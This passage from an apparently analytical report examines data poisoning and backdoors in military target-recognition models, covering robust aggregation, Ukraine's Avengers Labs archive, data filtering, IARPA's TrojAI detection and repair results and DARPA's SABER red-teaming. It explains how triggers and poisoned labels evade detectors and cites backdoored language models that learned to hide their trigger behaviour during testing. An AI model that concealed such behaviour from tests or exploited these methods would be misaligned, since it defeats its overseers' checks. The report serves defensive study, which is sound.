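| Trimmed mean, one from each end | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Clipping at 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Krum | 1 | 1 | 5 |

All of these rules need most sites to be honest. If the six sites that send 5 in the last column are working together, the median and Krum both return 5, while the average moves only part of the way there. Trimming works only if engineers cut at least as many values from each end as there are attackers. Krum is guaranteed to withstand $f$ attackers only if there are at least $2f+3$ sites, so ten sites can withstand three. The median and Krum also count every site equally, however many images it has, so an ally that registers six small sites can outvote four large ones.

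The median, the trimmed mean and Krum also assume that honest updates resemble one another, which is not true of the Arctic unit's update. An attacker who sends 5 looks exactly like that unit, so no calculation on the ten numbers can separate them. Somebody has to look at the unit's images or test its update on snow pictures from another source. The unit could also take the shared model and train it further on its own images. That would solve its own problem but leave the other nine sites no better prepared for snow.

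A patient attacker can send updates that stay within the normal range. If nine honest updates run from 0.6 to 1.4 in steps of 0.1, their median is 1.0. An attacker who adds another 1.4 raises the median to 1.05 with an update no higher than the highest honest one. Over a hundred rounds, shifts of this size could add up to 5, although the honest sites' later updates would pull the parameter part of the way back.

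### Experiments with participants whose data differ

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi studied this problem in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022). They gave simulated participants different mixtures of handwritten digits and found that several robust rules lost accuracy even with no attacker present. They also devised an attack in which malicious participants copy one honest participant's updates. That participant's data then count for too much, even though every update matches one that an honest participant produced.

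They proved that the problem has no complete solution. If $\delta$ is the share of attackers and $\zeta^2$ measures how much the honest participants' updates differ, then in the worst case every rule leaves an error at least proportional to $\delta\zeta^2$, however long training lasts. If the updates differ twice as much, the minimum error is four times as large. Their partial remedy, bucketing, averages the updates in small random groups before applying a robust rule, which makes the rule's inputs more alike. It would not help the Arctic unit, because when the ten updates are averaged in pairs, the unit's pair averages 3, the other four pairs each average 1, and the median is still 1.

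The most worrying result for armies is that an attacker can make a shared model misclassify rare objects. In *Attack of the Tails*, from 2020, Wang and colleagues taught a shared model to classify aeroplanes in Southwest Airlines colours as trucks. Hardly any honest participant had such pictures, so the honest updates did little to correct the error. An unusual missile launcher that only one ally has photographed is vulnerable for the same reason.

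Shejwalkar and colleagues were more reassuring in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), arguing that earlier studies had assumed far too many attackers and that simple defences that need little computation protect real services well. But the services they had in mind train across huge numbers of phones, of which an attacker might control one in a thousand or fewer. In a coalition of ten sites, one compromised site is 10 percent of the participants.

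These experiments mostly used digits, everyday photographs or text, which the researchers divided among simulated participants. Real allies differ in cameras, terrain and labelling rules at once, so $\zeta^2$ is probably larger for them. A fair military test would split real drone or radar images by country and sensor, and report accuracy for each site as well as the average.

### Ukraine's sealed platforms

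Ukraine has chosen sealed platforms over federated learning, and runs two of them. One is the Brave1 Dataroom, which is named after the government's defence technology cluster, Brave1, and runs on Palantir software. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, it opened in January 2026 with ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, especially the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Developers have to pass a security check. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reported that only Ukrainian industry could use it, mainly because the data are so sensitive. By June, more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software*.

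The public announcements do not say whether those companies can open individual images. EconoTimes notes that they also do not say who owns the data sets or whether Palantir may keep them or use them elsewhere. Palantir wrote in 2020 that it does not reuse clients' data for its own purposes, but that is a general policy, not a term of this agreement.

Avengers Labs, which holds the large labelled archive described earlier, is also open to foreigners. Its legal basis is a government resolution of March 12, 2026, which the law firm Asters summarises in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*. A company applies to Ukraine's defence ministry, which has 30 days to review the proposal. The access agreement must set out the territory and period of use, confidentiality terms, how the ministry will monitor compliance, and liability for breaches. Permission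 is never exclusive, and Ukrainian firms get it free. The resolution forbids direct access that would let anyone extract, copy or pass on the material. The ministry also excludes companies whose owners or managers have ties to Russia.

Foreign companies get the data free but must give Ukraine's armed forces licences for any software they build with it, according to Slovo i Dilo's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report. The licences contain no separate terms on human rights, because Ukraine considers the governments that get access responsible for obeying the Geneva Conventions. Developers choose their training material by category, such as trucks at night, and cannot watch the videos. UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, drawing on the same report, adds that the platform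 scores a finished model on its false alarms and missed targets. Developers can then load the model onto a drone, where a soldier picks a category such as "tanks" from a menu.

### The agreement with Britain

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, and President Volodymyr Zelensky signed the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* on August 24, 2026. The declaration, which is not legally binding, promises respect for each side's control over its own data, safeguards on intellectual property and exports, and joint assurance, meaning shared checks that systems work as they should. In exchange for access, Britain offered help from its universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the government's press release, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*.

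The practical terms followed a month later. LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026) reports that the British defence ministry is to choose up to 12 companies by competition, and that each must pass Ukrainian export control before it gets access. The first competition is for models that keep drones working when the radio link or satellite navigation fails. Livingstone (2026) notes in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine had shared combat data with allies before but had never let a foreign country use the system in which it trains its own models. To protect soldiers who are still fighting, Ukraine's defence ministry removes identifying details from the data and delays the data's release.

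Denmark's defence AI centre signed an agreement on Avengers Labs in November, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Denmark sign strategic AI cooperation documents*. Інше ТВ's *Україна представила свій бойовий технологічний досвід на NATO Edge 26* (2026) reports that Germany and Norway have instead arranged access to the DELTA battlefield system itself.

### What a developer cannot check

The restrictions help protect sensitive military information. The developer "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that training images could reveal where units operate, how they fight and how they choose targets. A sealed platform also limits the damage a hostile company can do. Each company trains its own model, so a company that sabotaged its training would spoil only its own product, rather than a model shared by all participants as in federated learning.

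But the seal makes bad labels much harder to find. Suppose a developer tests a model on 2,000 clips, each labelled "military truck" or "other vehicle", and 5 percent of the labels are wrong at random. The platform reports an error rate of 8 percent. By the earlier formula for random errors, the model's true error rate is only about 3.3 percent. The model and the labels disagree on 160 clips, and in about 97 of them the label is wrong. An engineer who sees only the score may spend months trying to fix the model, when opening those 160 clips would show in an afternoon that most of the disagreements come from bad labels.

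Poisoned data is even harder to find. An engineer looking through pictures of trucks might notice that twenty of them show tanks with orange panels, but a developer inside the platform sees only that the model has learned the category well. Removing identifying details may make the problem worse. The ministry has not published which details it removes, but if they include places and dates, a developer cannot tell whether all the images of tanks in winter come from one village, or whether a suspicious group of images came from the same unit.

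The platform's operators could do much of this checking for the developers. A developer would send back the ID numbers of the 160 disputed clips, and a cleared Ukrainian analyst would review the clips. At 30 seconds a clip, that takes 80 minutes. If a dozen companies dispute the same clip, the analyst should check it first. This method works best when each company tests its model on clips that were not used to train it, since a model can learn to repeat a wrong label.

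A Ukrainian deputy defence minister told Military Times, in *Ukraine opens battlefield AI data to allies in world first move* (2026), that the platform follows NIST standards and that large consulting firms audit it every year. These security audits mainly concern who can get into the system and do not normally check whether a picture labelled "truck" shows a truck. They also do not keep out footage of decoys, because, according to the same official, the people doing the fighting bring in the data themselves.

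### One fault in many models

By September, more than 30 Ukrainian companies were training models on Avengers Labs, and three of their products were already being used in combat, according to LB.ua. The detector in DELTA was trained on the same archive. British use may go beyond drones, since a defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain was considering using the data for decision support and target identification.

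Because the archive has so many users, a fault in it can undermine the common safeguard of having a second system confirm what the first one found. If models from two companies each miss 10 percent of a certain kind of launcher, and their errors are independent, both miss the same launcher 1 percent of the time. If half of each model's misses instead come from the same wrong labels in the archive, and the rest are independent, both miss the same launcher 5.3 percent of the time. With five such models, all of them miss it 5 percent of the time, compared with 0.001 percent if all their errors were independent. The three extra models barely reduce the chance of a miss, yet five reports of an empty field look like strong evidence that the field is empty.

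Using different data can remove this kind of error, but buying from different companies or using different network designs does not. A British company that adds its own images, labelled by its own staff, therefore gives the British army some protection that a better network would not. The Dataroom would be a weak second source of Shahed drone images if its pictures come from the same cameras and annotators as those in Avengers Labs, and the ministry has not published how much the two overlap.

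A shared archive also gives an enemy one target instead of forty. False data that would have spoiled a single company's model can now reach every company that picks the affected category. But a ministry can guard one archive better than forty small companies could guard their own, and a correction in a shared archive reaches everyone who trains on it afterwards.

Correcting the archive does not fix models that have already left the platform. If analysts discover that 300 launcher images are false, someone must identify which models trained on them, which drones carry those models, and who will retrain them. That requires a record of every version of the archive and every model trained on it. The contract terms that Asters lists cover confidentiality, monitoring and liability, but not a duty to warn developers about bad data. Individual agreements may include one. Without a warning, a company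 that has never seen the images would have no reason to suspect that its model needs retraining.

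## Detecting and removing poisoned data and compromised models

Before a ministry can warn developers about 300 false launcher images, someone has to find the images and identify the models trained on them. Engineers can guard against poisoned data when they store it, when they choose examples for training, during training, and when they inspect or repair the finished model. The early defences usually require the fewest resources. Later defences have to deal with whatever the earlier ones missed, often without access to the data that caused the problem.

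### What a digital signature proves

A cryptographic hash of an image is a checksum that nobody can practically reproduce with a different image. To sign an image, a drone's computer combines the hash with a secret key that only that drone holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that this exact file was signed with the drone's key.

A valid signature proves that the image has not changed since the drone signed it, but not that it showed the truth. If a drone films an inflatable tank and an annotator labels the image "tank", both signatures are valid. An enemy who steals a key can also sign whatever they like.

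Signatures work very well against an attacker who alters stored images. The pixel changes in a clean-label attack are nearly invisible to people, but they change the hash as much as replacing the whole picture would.

The US National Security Agency recommends digital signatures in *AI Data Security* (2025), which it wrote with the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, Britain and New Zealand. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) lists the defence industry and the owners of national security systems among the guide's intended readers. Some of the guide's ten recommended practices are ordinary computer security, such as encrypting data and wiping old drives. The most useful against poisoning are choosing trusted sources, checking hashes after storage and transfer, and recording every change in a signed ledger that people can add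 to but not delete from. Such ledgers usually include each entry's hash in the next entry, so rewriting an old entry would mean rewriting everything after it.

Using signatures takes some work with images, because harmless editing also breaks them. Under the guidance, engineers who keep a cropped or resized image should therefore store it as a new entry and document the change. If Ukraine's drones signed their footage, the signatures would stop matching once the defence ministry removed identifying details. The ministry would have to sign the edited version, and developers would have to trust its account of the changes.

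A ledger is most valuable after somebody discovers a problem. Suppose investigators learn that one annotator has worked for the enemy since March, and that this person labelled 4,000 of the archive's 400,000 images. If annotators sign their labels, a search finds the 4,000 in seconds. Otherwise, engineers may have to check all 400,000.

The NSA guidance also advises buyers to consider requiring suppliers to certify formally that their data and models are free of known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromised data, a supplier could sign it truthfully without ever having checked for any. For photographs and video, the guidance recommends content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, but cautions that these alone do not show whether the content is "true".

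### Screening the examples

Screening tools such as AutoDetect also flag good examples, and the work of reviewing them grows with the archive. Suppose 250 of 100,000 images are poisoned, and a filter catches 94 percent of the poisoned images but also flags 5 percent of the good ones. It flags 235 poisoned images and nearly 5,000 good ones, so fewer than one flagged image in twenty is poisoned. An analyst who spends 30 seconds on each would need just over a working week to review them. At the same false alarm rate, reviewing the flagged images from an archive of five million would take more than a working year.

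The filter also misses 15 poisoned images. In the simplified model of tanks with orange panels, 15 would still be enough to make the software report "truck", with a probability of 68 percent.

Engineers without time for a review could discard everything the filter flags, but this would remove a larger share of some kinds of clean images than others. This is because many filters look for images that differ from the rest. Suppose each image gets a strangeness score, and the scores of ordinary images follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Flagging everything above 1.64 removes 5 percent of ordinary images. If clean pictures of tanks in snow have the same spread but an average of 2, the filter removes 64 percent of them. If clean thermal images average 3, it removes 91 percent. A model trained on the remaining images would do worst at night and in winter.

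Hershkovitz warns that aggressive filtering can remove rare but valid examples, and that attackers can design poisoned examples to look like a legitimate minority. A filter could throw away real pictures of a new kind of tank armour and keep fakes that resemble common vehicles.

Filters designed for a known attack can be much more accurate. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) studies an attack that makes poisoned examples by blending real ones. These examples lie unusually close together, near the centre of the class under attack. One filter flags any example whose average distance to its nearest neighbours is too small, and another uses the distance to the centre of a class. Both found every poisoned example in two public image collections, with no false alarms.

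A filter that flags examples that are very similar to one another would probably do badly on drone video, because consecutive frames of a parked lorry are nearly identical. It might flag those frames and pass an unusual image of snow, while a filter for unusual images would do the opposite. An army that doesn't know which attack to expect could run both filters, but it would then lose both repetitive and unusual images that are clean.

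### Learning from a few verified examples

A filter can do better if an expert has already checked some of the images. Many defences start from a set of images verified as clean, but the set required can be impractically large. One defence described by Han and colleagues needs 10,000 verified images from a collection of 50,000 by default. The set must also contain no poisoned images. With one well-known detector, a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made the results worse than guessing.

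Han and colleagues' own method, SAGE, uses verified examples of both kinds, clean and poisoned. First, a network learns from a separate public collection to turn pictures into lists of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. SAGE then compares each unchecked image $i$ with every verified image $j$. With $s_{ij}$ for their similarity, $g_j=1$ for a verified poisoned image and $g_j=0$ for a clean one, the suspicion score is

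$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

The number $\tau$ sets how much weight the closest matches get. Suppose $\tau$ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to one verified poisoned image and 0.5 to each of nine clean ones. Its score is 0.86, even though nine of the ten verified images are clean. If its similarity to the poisoned image were 0.7, the score would be 0.45.

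SAGE does not adjust any parameters to fit the verified images, so a small set of them cannot cause the errors it would cause in a newly trained classifier. In tests on CIFAR-10 with three attacks that use no trigger, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2 percent of the training data. The attacks then succeeded at most 5 percent of the time. Against four backdoor attacks, the only competing method that reduced the success rate significantly further discarded so much data that the trained model's accuracy fell below 50 percent.

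Spreading the verified clean images across all classes mattered more than having many of them. An army could therefore have an analyst verify a few pictures of every vehicle type, including the rare ones, rather than hundreds of pictures of common tanks. The verified set should probably also include images taken in snow, at night and with each type of sensor, since an unpoisoned thermal image may otherwise resemble none of the verified ones.

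The main difficulty is getting the first poisoned examples. SAGE can help an army that has caught an annotator poisoning data and wants to find the other poisoned images, but not one that has never found a poisoned image. The tests also used everyday photographs, and a network that learned similarity from those may not measure it well in radar images.

### Limiting what each example can do

Engineers can also train a model so that a few examples cannot change it much, in case some poisoned ones get through. One approach limits how far each example can move the model's parameters and adds random noise to every training step. With enough noise, this gives a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. The NSA guidance recommends differential privacy for a different purpose, which is to keep secrets in the training data from leaking.

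In the simplest form of the guarantee, adding $k$ examples can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and an attacker adds 20 examples, the probability of a faulty model can rise from 1 percent to at most 7.4 percent. With 250 examples, the multiplier is about 72 billion, so the guarantee no longer provides a useful limit. The noise also reduces accuracy, and the cap reduces the influence of honest examples too. This most harms recognition of rare vehicles, which have few training examples.

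A second approach trains many models on separate slices of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Levine and Feizi proposed this method, called Deep Partition Aggregation, in 2020. A hash of each image determines which of, say, 101 slices it goes into. Each slice is used to train one model, and all 101 models classify every new image.

Suppose 71 models vote "tank" and 30 vote "truck". A poisoned image that an attacker adds lands in one slice, so it can change at most one vote. Twenty poisoned images could change the result to 51 against 50, and "tank" would still win. The 21st could reverse it. In general, if the winner has $a$ votes and the runner-up has $b$, the result survives any number of added images up to

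$$\frac{a-b-1}{2}$$

The guarantee holds however an attacker designs the poisoned images. Altering an existing image is more powerful than adding a new one, because the change in its hash can move it to another slice and so affect two models. For this result, the guarantee therefore covers at most ten altered images.

In practice, these guarantees cover only a small number of poisoned examples. Levine and Feizi could guarantee that adding nine images to a training set of 50,000 would not change the answer for at least half of the CIFAR-10 test photographs. Language models have been backdoored with 250 documents, far more than that guarantee covers, and training 101 large language models would cost too much anyway.

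Splitting the training data among models works even less well for small military data sets. Dividing the Dutch collection of 1,456 vehicle images into 101 slices would leave about 14 images for each model, or fewer than five per class on average if every image showed one vehicle. With 11 slices, each model would get about 132 images, but even a unanimous vote would withstand only five poisoned images.

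The vote can misclassify rare equipment even when the archive is large. If an archive has 60 pictures of an unusual launcher, only about 45 of the 101 slices will contain any of them. The other 56 models are trained without a picture of the launcher, and if most of them classify it as a lorry, they can outvote the models that were trained on it.

One minute of drone video of a decoy, at 25 frames a second, contains 1,500 frames, which would spread over all the slices if engineers assigned frames individually. To prevent this, they would have to assign all the frames from a flight to the same slice. The guarantee would then cover a number of poisoned flights rather than frames, which fits how an army collects data.

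### Looking for backdoors in finished models

An army that buys a finished model often cannot see its training data. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme to find out whether inspectors could detect a backdoor (which it calls a trojan) from the model alone. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes several years of competitions that began in 2020.

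The testers, led by NIST, built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The smallest were simple networks for spotting malicious files, and the largest were language models with up to nine billion parameters. Some triggers were patches, colour filters or phrases. In a simulation, other vehicles triggered a driving robot's backdoor by taking up positions beside or behind it, and the robot then chased them.

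In each round, research teams received some models labeled clean or backdoored and wrote software to tell the two apart. They sent the software to NIST, which ran it offline on hidden models so that nobody could adjust it by hand or look up an answer. The testers also tried to make the models accurate and resistant to evasion, since detectors could otherwise mistake ordinary errors for backdoors.

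The two methods that did best were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis calculates statistics of a model's parameters, such as their averages and extremes, and trains a second program to recognise the patterns that backdoors leave. It is usually fast and needs no images. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to images that makes the model give one particular wrong answer. In the orange-panel example, it would look for the smallest mark that makes the model label most pictures of tanks "truck". Something like the panel would be enough if the model had a backdoor, whereas a clean model should need a large change.

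The table gives AUROC scores, the same metric used for AutoDetect, but here they measure how well a method distinguishes backdoored models from clean ones. Random guessing scores 0.5. Where the table shows a range, it spans the best team's trigger inversion result from each of several rounds.

| Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | – | 0.86–0.93 |
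| Object detectors | 0.75 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Smaller language models | 0.95 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Agents trained by trial and error | 0.95–0.99 | 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity models | 0.72–0.99 | 0.71–0.99 |
| Large language models | – | 1.00 |

The object detectors are the closest to military target recognition. The best tool for them, ODSCAN, averaged 94 percent accuracy on 594 models, against 61 percent for methods adapted from image classifiers. Weight analysis did much worse on detectors. It also generally got weaker as models grew, because a backdoor in a large network can be spread over many more parameters and so changes each one less.

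The perfect score for large language models comes from a round with only 12 hidden test models, and Reese and colleagues also call this type of model a "security crisis". The winning tool, BAIT, searched for the attacker's chosen answer rather than the trigger. It tried each word or piece of a word as a beginning and checked whether the model completed the sentence with unusual confidence. On a wider set of 125 language models, BAIT scored 0.98.

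This works when the backdoor produces a fixed sentence, but there is no such sentence to find when the backdoor makes a model switch to German or rate one country's ships as harmless. The test models were also small by current standards, and Reese and colleagues list larger models, reasoning models and agents among the areas the programme left open.

### Where the detectors failed

Detectors often worked well in the round they were built for but poorly in others. One team's software for the third round of image classifiers worked poorly on models from the second and fourth. Some later entries handled several rounds, but moving from images to text required significant new work. Small differences in training, such as the number of training passes, could also make a detector less reliable, and an army's supplier may not use the same settings as the models used to develop the detector.

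Weaker backdoors, which work less often, were sometimes harder to find. To enter the language-model round, a backdoor had to work more than 95 percent of the time. The testers later tried the four best detectors, which had all scored perfectly, on 12 models with weaker backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. But in an earlier round with smaller language models, most detectors' scores fell by less than 0.05. Tests should include weak backdoors because an enemy with many tanks may accept a backdoor that hides only half of them.

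False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Clean models can accidentally learn misleading shortcuts, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. An enemy can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, and a detector may report it as one. The finding is still useful to engineers, who need to fix the model in either case. It is less useful to an official who wants to accuse a supplier of sabotage, because the shortcut may be accidental.

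That official would also want to see the trigger. Weight analysis gives only a probability, while trigger inversion produces a picture that is often unrecognisable. One team used image generators to make recovered triggers clearer, then asked 100 people to choose which of eight descriptions matched each one. 92 percent correctly identified a clownfish, but only 17 percent identified a strawberry and 5 percent a texture of elephant skin, which is worse than guessing.

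Half of the test models had backdoors, but the share among models on the market is probably far lower. Reese and colleagues report that searches of public model collections using TrojAI's methods found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. If only one model in 100 had a backdoor, about eleven of every twelve alarms would also be false for a detector with the same error rates as the building classifier in the earlier example.

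Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find. The attacker must control the training, not just poison a few images, so this attack is more of a concern with suppliers than with annotators. TrojAI's managers took the work as a reason to study repairs that do not require finding the backdoor first.

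### Repairing a model

TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity. With $S$ for the backdoor's success rate and $A$ for accuracy on ordinary inputs,

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{S_{\text{before}}-S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

A repair that lowers the attack's success rate from 95 to 5 percent and the model's accuracy from 90 to 85 percent scores 0.89. Destroying the model would also remove the backdoor, but it would score poorly because the model would lose its accuracy.

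Engineers can train the model further on clean images, but in the orange-panel example none of those images contradicts the backdoor. If they know the trigger, they can add 20 correctly labelled pictures of tanks with panels to the training set, alongside the 20 poisoned ones, which lowers the probability of "truck" from 75 to 41 percent. Removing the poisoned pictures and training again lowers it to 2 percent, the same as for any other tank.

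Other methods try to remove a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Pruning deletes the parts of a network that seem to serve the backdoor. In a method called selective amnesia, engineers first train the model on clean images with random labels to erase both its proper task and the backdoor. They then retrain it on the proper task with a small set of correct labels.

For networks that recognise street signs, the repairs ranged from poor to very good. Simple pruning scored 0.52 and left clean models with an accuracy of 51 percent. A method from the research institute SRI scored at least 0.94. It compares a network's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 clean reference pictures and corrects the difference. Afterwards, the backdoors worked 7 percent of the time. But SRI had developed the method on 288 similar networks, half of them with known backdoors, and few armies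 will have such a collection. In another test, the backdoors worked 18 percent of the time when the reference pictures came from the same setting and 29 percent when they came from a different one.

A simpler defense is to blur each incoming image without changing the model, since many triggers consist of fine detail. But the blur could make distant vehicles harder to tell apart, as heavy video compression can.

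Attempts to repair large language models mostly failed. The best entry scored 0.52, which overstates its success because clean models in the test (apparently nine of the 21) counted as fully repaired from the start. After its repairs, the attack still worked 66 percent of the time in the backdoored models. Another entry reduced this to about 40 percent, but its models then scored 25 percent on a four-choice general-knowledge test, the same as guessing.

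A failed repair may also make a backdoor harder to detect. Reese and colleagues cite experiments in which developers took language models that had backdoors and trained them to resist attacks. Some of the models instead became better at recognising their exact trigger, so the unwanted behaviour no longer appeared in tests even though it remained in the model. The report concludes that no current repair can guarantee complete removal.

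The surest way to make a model unlearn poisoned examples is to remove them and retrain it from scratch. Slicing the data also reduces this work, because only models whose slices contained a poisoned example need retraining. If 300 false images came from one flight, engineers with 101 models would retrain only one if they had assigned whole flights to slices, but about 96 if they had assigned each image separately.

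Faster methods adjust the finished model's parameters to approximate a model trained without the bad examples, but Hershkovitz calls such unlearning immature and costly. It also requires a list of the bad examples. If engineers know only that the tampering began in March, they can use a signed ledger to rebuild the February archive and retrain on it. This would exclude anything the enemy added later, but it would also exclude any examples of the armour that enemy crews have welded to their tanks since then.

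## Testing when the test data share the faults

Before crews use a model retrained on a cleaned archive, engineers usually test it on a random part of that archive held back from training. Any fault that survived the cleaning is therefore probably in the test images too.

### How a faulty model passes

In another version of the orange-panel example, the archive holds 12,500 images, of which 25 are poisoned. Engineers train on a random 10,000 and test on the other 2,500, so about 20 poisoned images go into training and five into the test set. Those five show tanks with orange panels but are still labeled "truck". The backdoored model classifies them as trucks, which the test counts as correct. A clean model classifies them as tanks and, all else equal, scores 0.2 percentage points lower than the backdoored model.

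Honest labelling errors can distort the result more. If 3 percent of the archive shows tanks under nets, and annotators labelled two-thirds of those as trucks, the test set has 75 such images and 50 of them are labelled wrongly. A model that calls all 75 trucks is marked wrong on 25, while a model that identifies every one correctly is marked wrong on 50. An engineer choosing by score would pick the worse model. Reviewing the images that model was marked wrong on would not help much either, because those are the 25 with correct labels.

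Splitting drone video randomly into training and test sets causes another problem, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. If engineers hold back one frame in five at random, 96 percent of the test frames have at least one adjacent frame in the training set. The score then mostly measures how well the model handles scenes it was trained on.

The US defence department's manual on testing AI systems, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), separates four kinds of data set.

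| Data set | Where the examples come from | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Real or synthetic data | Developers, to train the model |
| Validation | The same population as the training set | Developers, to adjust the training settings |
| Test | Possibly the same population again | Developers and testers, to measure the finished model |
| Independent test | No example in common with the other sets, and some new conditions | Testers only |

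Only the independent set is likely to expose the faults above, and even that depends on how testers build it. A different frame from the same flight, labelled by the same annotator, is technically not a shared example. The manual also calls for the set to represent real operations and grow over time, which should encourage testers to include new flights.

### What a perfect score proves

If a model fails in a share $p$ of cases, it gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that a perfect score leaves plausible, with 95 percent confidence:

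$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 trials and no failures, the limit is about 1 percent. Getting it down to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials.

The trials must be independent, and 300 frames of video usually are not. If they come from ten flights, and all the frames from one flight succeed or fail together, the test amounts to ten trials and the limit on the failure rate is 26 percent. The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions tested. If 15 of 300 independent trials took place at night, the failure rate at night could be as high as 18 percent, and if none took place in snow, the test sets no limit on the failure rate in snow.

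Backdoors are much harder to find by random testing. If a trigger appears in one scene in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1 percent chance of including it, and a 95 percent chance would require about three million tests. Even if a test includes the trigger, testers might not notice the error it causes, because a model with an ordinary error rate of 5 percent makes about 500 other errors in 10,000 tests. The enemy can still make the trigger common in battle, for example by putting orange panels on every tank on the morning of an attack.

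### Ninety percent confident, 25 percent right

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but reported 90 percent confidence. He blamed the training data.

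These were a general's spoken remarks, with no number of images and no published test behind them. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the account does not show which of them did the damage. It is still a clear example of poor calibration. A model is well calibrated if its reported confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 detections at 90 percent confidence are correct. Engineers sort the test results into groups by confidence and average the gaps:

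$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of results in group $b$. On Simpson's figures, the gap was 65 percentage points.

Poor calibration matters because people use a model's confidence to decide what to check. If analysts had reviewed only detections below 80 percent confidence, most of the 2021 program's detections would have gone unchecked, and three in four would have been wrong. Fusion software that weighs sources by confidence would also have given them too much weight.

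Engineers can often correct overconfidence after training. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a number chosen on held-back images. This changes the model's confidence but not its answers. With two classes and a divisor of 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so "90 percent" becomes "75 percent". But if the held-back images come from the original sensor, on which the model's "90 percent" answers are right 90 percent of the time, the best divisor is 1, which leaves its confidence unchanged.

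Label errors shared by the training and test data can hide the problem completely. In the example with tanks under nets, two-thirds of the training labels are "truck", so the model predicts "truck" with 67 percent confidence. Two-thirds of the test labels are also "truck", so the measured calibration error for this group is zero, although the model is wrong about every tank in it.

Newer public figures for military models measure other things. The 2024 comparison of Maven with human analysts, which Air Force Times repeated in 2026, covers accuracy but not confidence levels. An Air Force experiment with AI battle planning, described in Breaking Defense (2025), found subtle errors that take an expert to spot, such as plans that lacked the right sensor for the weather.

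### Test data from somewhere else

Engineers can get a better test by holding out whole flights, places or seasons instead of random frames. If the archive covers eight districts, they can train on seven and test on the eighth, then repeat this for each district. The lowest of the eight scores usually predicts how the model will do in a new district better than the average does.

An army can get labels that don't depend on the original annotators by filming its own vehicles on a training range, some of them under camouflage nets, because it already knows what each vehicle is. The weakness is that the footage shows the army's own vehicles in its own country, although captured vehicles can help.

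For images of the enemy, a second team can relabel part of the test set. Relabeling only the images on which the model and the label disagree finds many bad labels, but it misses every case in which the model has learned the annotators' mistake. If a model agrees with 1,900 labels and 40 of those are wrong, checking a random 150 of the 1,900 has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of the wrong labels.

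Simulation can cover conditions nobody has filmed, within the limits described earlier. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, recommended that the Pentagon give testers and contractors shared, validated simulation tools so that each programme does not build its own. It also recommended that contracts require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, because testers cannot examine a model they don't know about.

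### SABER and deliberate attacks

Testers can also attack a system as a "red team" playing the enemy. In March 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started a programme for this called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations of attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. The results may not carry over to the field.

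The programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, set out the plan in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). The red team combines physical tricks, attacks on models, hacking and electronic warfare. In the first exercise it tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle on rough terrain, and in the second it tries to make an autonomous drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise lasts nine months and contains four experiments. The red team must consider several sensors at once, such as cameras and laser rangefinders. DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) adds that the team will get different amounts of information about the system, to show how much inside knowledge helps an attacker.

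Bastian's measure of the red team's effectiveness is

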